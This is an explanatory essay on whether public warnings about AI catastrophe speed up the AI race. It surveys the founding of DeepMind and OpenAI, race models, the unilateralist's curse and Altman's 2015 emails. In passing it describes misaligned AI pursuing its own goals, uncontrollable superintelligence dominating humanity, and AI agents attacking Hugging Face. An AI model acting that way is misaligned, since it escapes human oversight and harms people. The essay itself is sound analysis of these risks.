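# Whether Public Warnings About AI Danger Accelerate the Race They Warn Against

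## The claim that warning about AI speeds it up

Public warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe go back more than two decades. Philosophers, computer scientists and campaigners gave the early warnings, and employees and heads of AI companies have since joined them. A warning here means any public statement that advanced AI may cause catastrophic harm, whoever makes it. Most warnings are about either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans. The people giving them fear that humans will lose control of such systems, and some think human extinction is a real possibility.

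Several companies are trying to build these systems, and governments, especially those of the United States and China, want their countries to lead. Developers or states are in a race when they hurry to build more powerful AI before their rivals do and are less cautious as a result. Most people who warn about AI danger want the race to slow down or stop. Their critics, and some of those who give the warnings, suspect that the warnings helped start the race and now help keep it going.

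"Doomers" is a nickname that opponents gave to people who expect AI to destroy humanity. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, the essayist Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) argued that these people inspired the creation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and of other leading laboratories by spreading the belief that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful. He thought they were now persuading Western governments of the same thing, and he expected similar results. A writer in Salon (2024) had already gone further, saying that historically "no group has done more to accelerate the race to build AGI".

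Both writers, however, count much more than warnings. The Salon writer's list includes helping to found AI companies and giving them early money, and Landau-Taylor adds a recruiting pipeline that sent talented researchers to the laboratories. Someone who funds a laboratory has helped to build AI, whatever effect warnings have. The harder question is whether telling the world that AI is dangerous, by itself, makes the danger come sooner.

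### Why the claim troubles people who warn

Many people who warn about AI justify doing so as harm prevention. They think one should warn because, and to the extent that, the warning prevents serious harm to others. Suppose a walker knows that a footbridge has rotted through and sees a stranger heading for it. The walker ought to call out, because the harm is grave, the stranger does not know about it, shouting takes almost no effort, and a stranger who hears will very probably turn back. But if the shout would startle the stranger into running onto the bridge, the walker's reason for shouting would become a reason to keep quiet or to find another way to help.

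Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* offers a similar case about AI. The narrator imagines a neighbour in the same apartment building who experiments with explosive chemicals. The narrator calls the police, who search the apartment, confiscate the equipment and take the neighbour in for questioning. The story is meant to illustrate everyone's position in relation to the companies trying to build AGI. Calling the police works because they can remove the chemicals and don't want them for themselves. The audience for a public warning about AI includes engineers, investors and defence ministries, and some of them may want the technology.

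The claim that warning about AI speeds it up is a serious objection to people who warn in order to prevent harm, because their whole reason for speaking is the effect on listeners. It is a weaker objection to people who warn for other reasons, such as a belief that the public has a right to know what may happen to it.

### Two messages in one warning

A warning about catastrophic AI implies that AI will be very powerful, because the danger depends on that power. A listener may believe the claim about power and ignore the claim about danger.

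Holden Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the early work on AI safety, when he wrote *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023). The essay calls the point that AI could be a huge deal, and soon, something of a prerequisite for understanding the topic, but Karnofsky was nervous about making it. He had titled an earlier series of essays "most important century" partly because he hoped such a long time frame would excite the wrong people less, and he accepted podcast invitations for the series but did not seek them out. He also told a story about a friend who hears the argument for caution and sets out to build powerful AI as fast as possible.

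A listener can also understand both messages and build anyway. A reply to *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, invents a conversation in which the listener is told that a machine smarter than humans could kill everyone. The listener thinks this sounds like a business plan and, when reminded about the killing, says somebody else will build the machine if they don't. The conversation is a joke and proves nothing about real founders, but it illustrates why explaining the danger better might not help with a listener who believes that holding back would change nothing.

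Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argued in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning about AI may be sincere and still work as advertising. If AI can wipe out civilization, he reasoned, it can surely deal with a customer's email. He was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a post saying that his alarm was no marketing stunt. Serazio had studied more than seventy AI commercials, which is evidence about how companies sell AI, but he offers only an argument, without figures, that fear of extinction brings in customers.

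### Who raised the worry

The worry predates the current race. Landau-Taylor recalls that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement to raise awareness of AI risk why they thought their campaign would help, when it might inspire people to speed up the research. One of them ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation devoted to the danger. By Landau-Taylor's account, both knew the objection and thought it entirely plausible that the campaign would make things worse, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risks. The account rests on his memory of private conversations, which he wrote down more than eleven years later.

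Issawiki's *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety* records the most quoted remark, which Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, made on Twitter in January 2021. He asked whether any intervention had yet clearly reduced the risk from AI, and said his own impression was that all the talk about the danger had "clearly increased it quite a bit". Arguments about safety had helped to interest many of the ablest AGI researchers he knew in the subject, and he named Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as an influence. He thought this had probably accelerated progress toward AGI meaningfully, and as far as he could tell it had done little to make the systems safer.

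Nielsen was well placed to notice such a pattern, but his acquaintances were a small and unusual sample. He also could not know what they would have done if they had never read Bostrom, since talented young scientists had other reasons to find AI interesting. Alexander Berger, another leader of Open Philanthropy, retold the argument more carefully on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He reported Nielsen's view that concern about AI had helped to cause the creation of OpenAI and DeepMind (later bought by Google) and had sped up AI overall. Berger would not say that Nielsen was right, or that such an effect would clearly be bad. He complained that he had not seen the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and had taken up AI risk as a cause, seriously consider the possibility.

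In January 2023, Karnofsky reported and rejected the view that efforts to raise awareness had done more harm than good by drawing investment into AI. He pictured a world without those efforts as having almost no awareness of the major risks and no community working on them. That world might have more time before dangerous AI arrived, but on balance it seemed worse to him. Later that year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the worry much wider publicity by saying that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI, had done more than anyone to speed up AGI.

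The claim came back in force in 2026, from people who disagree about whether the warnings were right. Early in the year the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the doomers had given the AI companies free publicity and had encouraged the White House to see the technology as critical to the nation's survival. Marcus thinks the warners oversold AI, whereas the blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, assumes they were right. He had joined effective altruism around 2013, and he wrote in the week when news broke that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He regrets that many people who feared AI took key roles in the companies that advanced it. The complaint therefore doesn't depend on whether the warnings were true, because exaggerated and accurate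 warnings could both attract people to build AI.

### Three claims and how to test them

People who say that warning about AI speeds it up often treat three claims as one: that warnings inspired the founding of particular companies, that they sped up the whole race, and that they did more harm than good. Each claim needs its own evidence, and testing each one means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the warnings.

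The claim that warnings led to OpenAI's founding depends on whether the same people would have started the same company at about the same time without the warnings. AFP's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) reports that OpenAI's backers, including its first investor, Elon Musk, founded it in part because they feared that AI would end up in the hands of Google. That is good evidence that a fear about AI moved them, but it doesn't show where the fear came from, since a person can distrust Google without having read anything about extinction.

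The speed claim is that warnings made dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, or with less preparation, than they would have otherwise. This is stronger than the founding claim, that OpenAI owes its existence to warnings. Even if the founding claim is true, the speed claim is false if other laboratories would have made the same advances at the same time. One reader of the *Toxoplasma* post took roughly this position, granting that Altman might be right about Yudkowsky's part in OpenAI's origin but doubting that OpenAI had been pivotal for AI capabilities. Another reader thought OpenAI had sped things up, but neither offered a measurement.

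The claim that warnings did net harm requires comparing the world with them to the world without them. Suppose, using invented dates, that warnings brought a dangerous capability forward from 2034 to 2031, but also led researchers to start work on controlling it in 2014 instead of 2029. The researchers would have 17 years to prepare instead of five. Karnofsky's defence of awareness-raising relies on this kind of trade-off. It fails if the extra years of research produced little, as Nielsen suspected. Warnings could also do harm without speeding up AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes that sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 provoked a backlash. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by 2025–2026 many political decisions were driven by AI's opportunities and not its risks. He gives this as his impression, and his company takes part in the race.

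None of these comparisons is easy to make, partly because cause and effect run in both directions. The *Toxoplasma* post argues that talk of doom and progress in AI feed each other. Yudkowsky had written about the danger for many years, but his article in *Time* and his TED talk came only after big advances in AI. The fact that warnings and investment rose together therefore doesn't show which one drove the other.

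The effect of a warning also depends on the public mood when it appears. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared two resignations from Anthropic seven months apart. Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post, which warned that the world was in peril, drew about a million views in 48 hours. Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days. Lichtenberg explains the difference by timing, since opposition to new data centers had become a majority view in between. If that is right, some of what followed Coxon's post was due to the public mood rather than to the post.

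Karnofsky compared all the warnings with none of them, but anyone deciding whether to speak today would be adding one more warning to a great many. A commenter on the *Toxoplasma* post guessed that hype and much larger incentives now far outweigh any push that warners could add, though the commenter also found this thought somewhat uncritical. henryaj concedes that the counterfactual is unknown and that perhaps everything would have happened anyway.

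### Who warns, and who listens

People who warn about AI differ in what they know and what they stand to gain. Scholars and campaigners such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky were the first to warn, and they don't sell AI. Employees have inside knowledge, and they usually warn as they leave. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the risk. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI a year later, writing that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Some employees now warn without leaving. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

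The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, which blurs the line between employees and companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own, and that they are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. A company that gives such a warning is also describing its own product, so listeners have a reason to be suspicious that they would not have with a philosopher.

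An entrant is a person, company or state that joins the race after hearing a warning. Warnings could produce entrants through three channels. The founder channel consists of people who start or join AI laboratories, and its main cases are DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The second channel is investors, and opinion is split on how they respond to warnings. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) cites one analyst who reasons that a grave threat makes spending on AI a necessity rather than a luxury. It also cites the investor Paul Kedrosky, who says some of his peers fear the talk could backfire on shareholders by leading the White House to take a piece of the company.

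Governments are the third group, and they have the most power to speed up the race or slow it down. Landau-Taylor expects the United States to develop AI for military purposes, as he says it has done with every important new technology for a hundred years. Yet within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development.

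## How a warning can become a reason to build

In Karnofsky's story, a friend hears a warning about AI and sets out to build it because they learn about its power before its danger. The speaker wants to explain that AI could become extremely powerful within our lifetimes and that building it in a hurry could be disastrous. The speaker starts with the power because it is easier to understand, and because nobody cares about the danger of haste until they believe in the power. The friend accepts the first point, decides that people or countries they like must build AI first, and runs off to help before taking in the second. Karnofsky has written that he saw something like this happen in several significant cases, but he gave no examples, so it's unclear how often warnings go wrong this way.

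### Competition and caution

In an earlier essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky had named the two ways of thinking. In the competition frame, the main question is who will first build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Someone who thinks this way may want to speed up AI in less authoritarian countries or support laboratories whose leaders seem wise. In the caution frame, the main question is whether haste will make everyone lose. The worst outcome on Karnofsky's list is misaligned AI, which pursues its own goals instead of helping people. Someone worried about that may want more trust between the great powers, less money for AI research and more time.

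Karnofsky took both frames seriously but expected people to overrate competition. He thought people get more excited about helping good guys beat bad guys than about avoiding a disaster that nobody intended, and that they are too sure who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured laboratory is exciting and can make money. It is also easier to fear falling behind a rival than to fear software with the wrong goals. These are one observer's expectations and are not based on a study of real audiences.

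The frames can also combine. Karnofsky noted that a person could accept the case for caution and still favour moving quickly, hoping to give one country a large enough lead that it could then slow down. Someone who understands the whole warning may therefore still join the race.

### Attention hazard

Stories about all-powerful machines are old, but a warning about AI may still increase the danger by drawing attention to the idea. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm, or enables someone to cause it. In one kind, an attention hazard, merely drawing notice to a potent idea increases the risk, even if the idea is already public. His example is a country that worries about attacks with viruses. An adversary could do harm in countless ways and has to search for the best one. If the country's experts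 keep discussing how to defend against viruses, they point the adversary toward that method.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because Bostrom's adversary wants to do harm and most people who build AI don't. But ambitious founders also have to choose among many projects, and they learn from a warning that one of these could matter more than all the others. The effect should be smaller for people who already work on AI. Bostrom's term covers only true information, so it wouldn't strictly apply if, as Marcus thinks, the warnings oversold AI.

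Bostrom did not conclude that people should keep quiet. He wrote that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He thought the best response to the danger of partial information may be to give more information. This applies to Karnofsky's friend, who came away with only half of the argument. Bostrom acknowledged that efforts to think about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future, might do more harm than good, but he liked to believe that they reduce the risk on balance.

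### When entering would lower the risk

Suppose a listener cares only about preventing a catastrophe and is sure that a rival will build powerful AI in any case. Let R be the chance of catastrophe if the rival builds it first, and M the chance if the listener does. Let w be the listener's chance of being first after joining the race, and d the risk that an extra racer adds by making everyone hurry. If the listener stays out, the risk is R. If the listener joins, the risk is wM + (1 − w)R + d. Joining lowers the risk only if

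w(R − M) > d

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the rival builds first (R) and 10% if the listener does (M), and the listener has a 30% chance of being first (w). Joining then cuts the risk by 3 percentage points, before counting the risk added by having another racer. If the extra racer adds 1 point, the total falls from 20% to 18% and joining helps. If it adds 5 points, the total rises to 22%, so joining makes a catastrophe more likely, even if the listener joined to prevent one.

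These numbers are invented, but the inequality shows what an entrant has to get right. Sam Altman used the same kind of reasoning in his 2015 emails to Elon Musk, which focus on who should be first. The term d is easier to forget because it includes how one's own entry affects other people's caution.

Entrants can also easily overrate their own safety. If d is 1 point, joining helps only when the listener's M is below about 16.7%. If the listener's true M is 18%, the gain shrinks to 0.6 points and joining raises the total risk to 20.4%. If d is 5 points, M must be below about 3.3%, which means the listener must be roughly six times as safe as the rival.

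The calculation also changes if the rival might never build the system. Suppose there is a 30% chance that nobody else does. If the listener stays out, the risk is then 14% (70% of 20%). If the listener joins and is sure to build in the end, the risk is 18% with a rival and 10% without one, or 15.6% overall. The listener should now stay out even if d is only 1 point.

Several people who reason alike can turn a cautious motive into a race. Suppose four founders each believe that their own laboratory would carry a 10% risk and any other laboratory 20%. Each calculates that joining would lower the overall risk from 20% to 18%, and joins. If all four are no safer than the original rival, the risk stays at 20%. If each also adds 1 point, it rises to 24%. Each arrival also gives the others new evidence that somebody else will build the system if they don't.

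The same thing could happen between countries. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a country that races may convince its opponent that racing is the only safe choice. The belief that a race is inevitable could then cause one.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if people's estimates of a new laboratory's safety are right on average, the founder most likely to start one is the one who rates its safety most highly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. When several people who want only the common good each decide independently whether to undertake a project, a harmful project will go ahead if just one of them overestimates its value enough.

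If each of N people has a chance p of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Bostrom and colleagues gave an example in which the project's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person wrongly approves the project about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50%, and with ten it is above 80%. No one in the example is selfish or biased, but founders of AI companies can also expect money and fame, which probably push their estimates upward.

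Karnofsky's essay on the two frames reports an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Some respondents put the chance that misaligned AI would drastically damage the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. When informed people disagree this much, someone will nearly always believe that joining the race is a good idea.

The curse also applies to people who warn. Suppose a hundred researchers know a persuasive argument that AI could be powerful and deadly, and ninety-nine of them think publishing it would attract more builders than it would deter. The hundredth publishes it, and nobody can take it back. But if publishing is beneficial, it is good that one person was enough. The curse is therefore a reason for warners to consult each other, but not a reason to keep quiet.

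Bostrom and colleagues offer a possible case from 1939. The physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, so a chain reaction could cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He feared such a weapon and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he came to see the danger as a reason to build one. He confided in colleagues, which by this account set off the British atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

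As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position would act alone less readily. They might share their reasoning, hold a vote, imagine how a vote would go, or require a higher estimate before acting. In one worked example, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but each of four people able to act should do so only if their own estimate exceeds 1, the size of a typical error. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

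Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history may not support their principle, since much progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, makes this objection central to its argument. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that a fair vote on Ellsberg's leak might have included outsiders. The objection supports people who warn about AI more than people who enter the race, because Ellsberg, like a warner, gave the public information and did not build anything.

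### Racing to the Precipice

Once several teams have entered, competition affects how careful each can be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds first. The winner's AI works well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

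A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Listeners who come to see AI development as a competition in effect raise e.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The team keeps cutting until the expected gain and loss are equal, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams mean less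 safety, because a team that would seldom have won has little to lose by taking risks.

The next two versions give teams more information. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and in the other, every team knows everyone's. With enmity at its maximum of 1 and μ set at 2, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
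| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk in this model because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. With enmity at 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which brings an 80% chance of disaster. Halving enmity cuts the 60% risk in the table to 20%.

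However, extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. It can also be safer for teams to know one another's capabilities when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking.

Warnings could affect several of these quantities. They may bring in more teams, and a warning that a laboratory is close to a breakthrough conveys information about its capability. But the model takes the number of teams as given, and no team in it can decline to race or stop partway. It can therefore show how much harm extra entrants might do, but not whether warnings attract them.

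### What later models change

The finding about information does not always hold. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck, so a small lead might improve a state's chances a lot or only a little. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, unless small leads largely decide the race.

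Ignorance can also cause racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

How a team behaves when it is behind also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study of competing states, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds off using a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so appetite for risk alone did not explain their behavior. They had far less at stake than a company or a government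 would, but the result suggests that late entrants could be the least careful.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can choose to stop, an option that *Racing to the Precipice* left out. Each firm's profits grow with its own technology, and the chance of a disaster that ends all profits rises as the leading firm advances. If the danger is low, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. If the danger is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expressed a similar preference in January 2026, when both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused.

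Whether the firms then manage to stop depends on how quickly each can see the other stop and how much they trust each other. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If detection is slow, both may race until disaster strikes. If each strongly suspects that the other would never stop, they always race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first, so it is not always better.

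In this model, warnings can help. A warning that convinces both firms that the danger is high turns their contest into a coordination problem, which they may be able to solve. A warning that the other side will never stop has the opposite effect, because it destroys the trust they would need to coordinate.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference coordination might make by modelling three laboratories during the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories finish this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while laboratories under a common limit on research take 69 months with a chance of about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote as an illustration, so the size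 of the gap is not a forecast.

Gan's reasoning applies directly to d. A catastrophe at one laboratory would ruin all of them, but each laboratory counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go. A self-interested entrant therefore ignores part of the risk it adds. In the main version of the model, each laboratory also races harder as more join. In another version, laboratories can slow down as more join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

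His results are discouraging for founders who hope to set a good example, because when one laboratory slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. All the laboratories would slow down if they published their findings immediately, since none could then get ahead, but Gan points out that real laboratories publish late and keep some research private.

### When the listener has no reason to be first

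In the inequality, the only reason to join is the gap between R and M. A frightening warning does not close that gap by itself. If the listener thinks the rival would cause a catastrophe with 90% probability and their own team with 80%, the gain from a 30% chance of being first is still 3 percentage points. A warning that AI is deadly in careless hands can even widen the gap, because it raises R while listeners still think of themselves as careful.

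This reason to build first fails if the listener believes that nobody who builds the system will be able to control it. The danger is then the same whoever builds it, so being first prevents nothing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies this argument to states. It adds the loss of human control over AI to two familiar dangers of arms races, losing to a rival and provoking a war. A state that won the race might hope to dominate the others, but a superintelligence it couldn't control could dominate everyone, including the winner.

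Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables to show how much such dangers change a state's choice. In the usual picture, two states that both refrain from racing get 3 points each, two that both race get 2 each, and a lone racer gets 4 while the other gets nothing. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff when both race to 1, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe for everyone, and the lone racer's payoff to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate the rest.

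Racing is now no better than restraint if the other state refrains. But if the other state races, racing still earns 1 point and restraint earns none, so a state unsure of its rival would lean towards racing even with the revised numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also rely on the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race regardless.

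People who believe that nobody can control AI don't always hold back either. A listener like the one in the LessWrong joke, who is sure somebody will build the system anyway, has no reason to be first but may still join for money or fame.

Few founders are likely to hold such a bleak view. Someone who thinks control is difficult but possible, and that their own team has the best chance of achieving it, still sees a gap between R and M. Karnofsky prefers messages about how AI could harm the people who build it, because those messages challenge a team's confidence that it can keep control.

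## How fear of AI fed the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

The founders of four leading AI laboratories knew of the warnings about AI before they started. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman set up DeepMind in London in 2010. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others set up OpenAI in 2015. A group that had left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Most of these founders also found AI fascinating, and some wanted money, fame or control, so the warnings may only have given them a respectable reason to do what they already wanted. Their resemblance to the friend in Karnofsky's story, who hears that AI is dangerous and runs off to build it, may therefore be superficial.

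The best evidence of the founders' motives is what they wrote at the time, before they knew how their companies would turn out. Memories are weaker evidence because people make their reasons sound neater afterwards. Claims by someone who gains from being believed are weaker still, and much of the public evidence about OpenAI's beginnings comes from a lawsuit between its founders.

### DeepMind and its first investors

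Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and computer game designer, had a doctorate in neuroscience, and Legg had written a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis, that the two bonded at a lecture on AI risk in 2009. That account relies on memories of an event long past, but Legg expressed his fear in a written interview in 2011, naming AI as his number one risk for the century. He guessed that the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI was anywhere from 5% to 50%, and added that nobody had a good estimate.

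Legg built AI despite fearing it, but Hassabis seems to have been drawn to it mainly by enthusiasm. In a talk at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), his interviewer recalled DeepMind's 2010 ambition to solve intelligence and then solve everything else, and Hassabis said its broad arcs had gone unbelievably well. Mallaby portrays him as a scientist who hopes to surpass Newton and Einstein. Hassabis also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the hero of a science fiction novel who plays a decisive part in a conflict between two intelligent species. These aims gave him enough reason to build AI even if no one had warned of its dangers.

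The danger of AI shaped how Hassabis planned to build it. By Mallaby's account, he thought the safest course was for one project to reach superintelligence alone. He imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre, rather like the Manhattan Project. The plan could work only if nobody else set up a rival.

People who worried about AI also helped DeepMind raise money. Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people, records that Hassabis met Thiel there and won his backing. Business Insider, retelling a New York Times report, describes their 2010 meeting. Hassabis had prepared for a year and, knowing that Thiel loved chess, talked about how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same value.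 Thiel agreed to meet the three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant investment.

Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear. Mallaby writes that DeepMind appealed to him partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. But he had met a DeepMind founder through the community that worried about AI, at a time when few investors took AGI seriously.

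It is hard to say how much of that community's existence was due to warnings. In his earliest writing, in the 1990s, Yudkowsky urged people to build superintelligence as quickly as possible, and he founded his institute in 2000 to build it. Within a few years he turned his attention to the danger, but the conference still attracted people who were thrilled by the prospect of superintelligence. If Yudkowsky had never changed his mind, he might well have held the same conference, and Hassabis might still have met Thiel there.

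Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a clearer case of an investor moved by the warnings. Yudkowsky's writing had convinced him that AI was dangerous. Tallinn has corrected people who credit him, alongside Thiel, with getting DeepMind started. His fund stayed out of the first round, invested in the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. He said his aim was to "displace money that doesn't care" by buying shares that careless investors might otherwise have bought.

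Tallinn could displace careless investors only if they were ready to fund DeepMind, in which case his money did not speed it up. Otherwise, he displaced nobody and helped keep a new AI laboratory going. According to Mallaby, DeepMind became so short of money that it sold itself to Google in 2014, and Thiel had dropped out more than a year earlier. This suggests that DeepMind would not have raised at least some of Tallinn's money elsewhere.

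### How Musk and Altman came to the idea

Musk was another early investor in DeepMind. The New York Times has reported that Hassabis first alarmed him about AI when Musk said he wanted to settle Mars as a refuge from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow the settlers there. The story is a recollection, but if it is accurate, Musk first became afraid of AI in a private conversation with a man who was building it, and scholars and campaigners could not have prevented that by keeping quiet.

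In early 2014 Musk tried to buy DeepMind, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity, but Google bought it instead. Mallaby thinks Musk may have helped bring about Google's purchase by boasting to its co-founder Larry Page about his stake in DeepMind. Musk then began denouncing Hassabis as an evil genius, citing a computer game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had once worked on.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. In August, Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. His bid for DeepMind came before the book, so the book probably strengthened a fear he already had.

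The warnings' influence on Altman is easier to trace. In early 2015, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, he published two blog posts on machine intelligence. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He also asked governments to regulate the work, and wrote that ideal regulation would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Karnofsky, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running Yudkowsky's institute. Because Altman wrote the posts before OpenAI existed, they are the best evidence that a founder had listened to the people giving warnings.

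Fortune (2025) also quotes Altman recalling that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort. If he remembers correctly, he was telling people about this ambition months before he published those posts about his fear of AI. He may have read Bostrom by then, though, so the fear could still have come first.

### The emails of 2015

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking a lot about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. He added that if AI was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The project could recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers and pay them as a successful start-up would, while a nonprofit held the technology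 for the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the court file.

Altman's email is the strongest evidence that fear of AI led to OpenAI. He had taken in the case for caution, because the first option he mentioned was stopping AI development. He dismissed that as impossible without giving a reason. He also didn't say why another developer would be safer than Google, or ask whether a new competitor would make Google hurry, although the case for entering depends on both. It was a short email to an acquaintance, and he may have had arguments that he did not write down. But within three sentences he went from saying that nobody could stop AI to proposing to build it, and the fourth sentence was about recruitment and pay.

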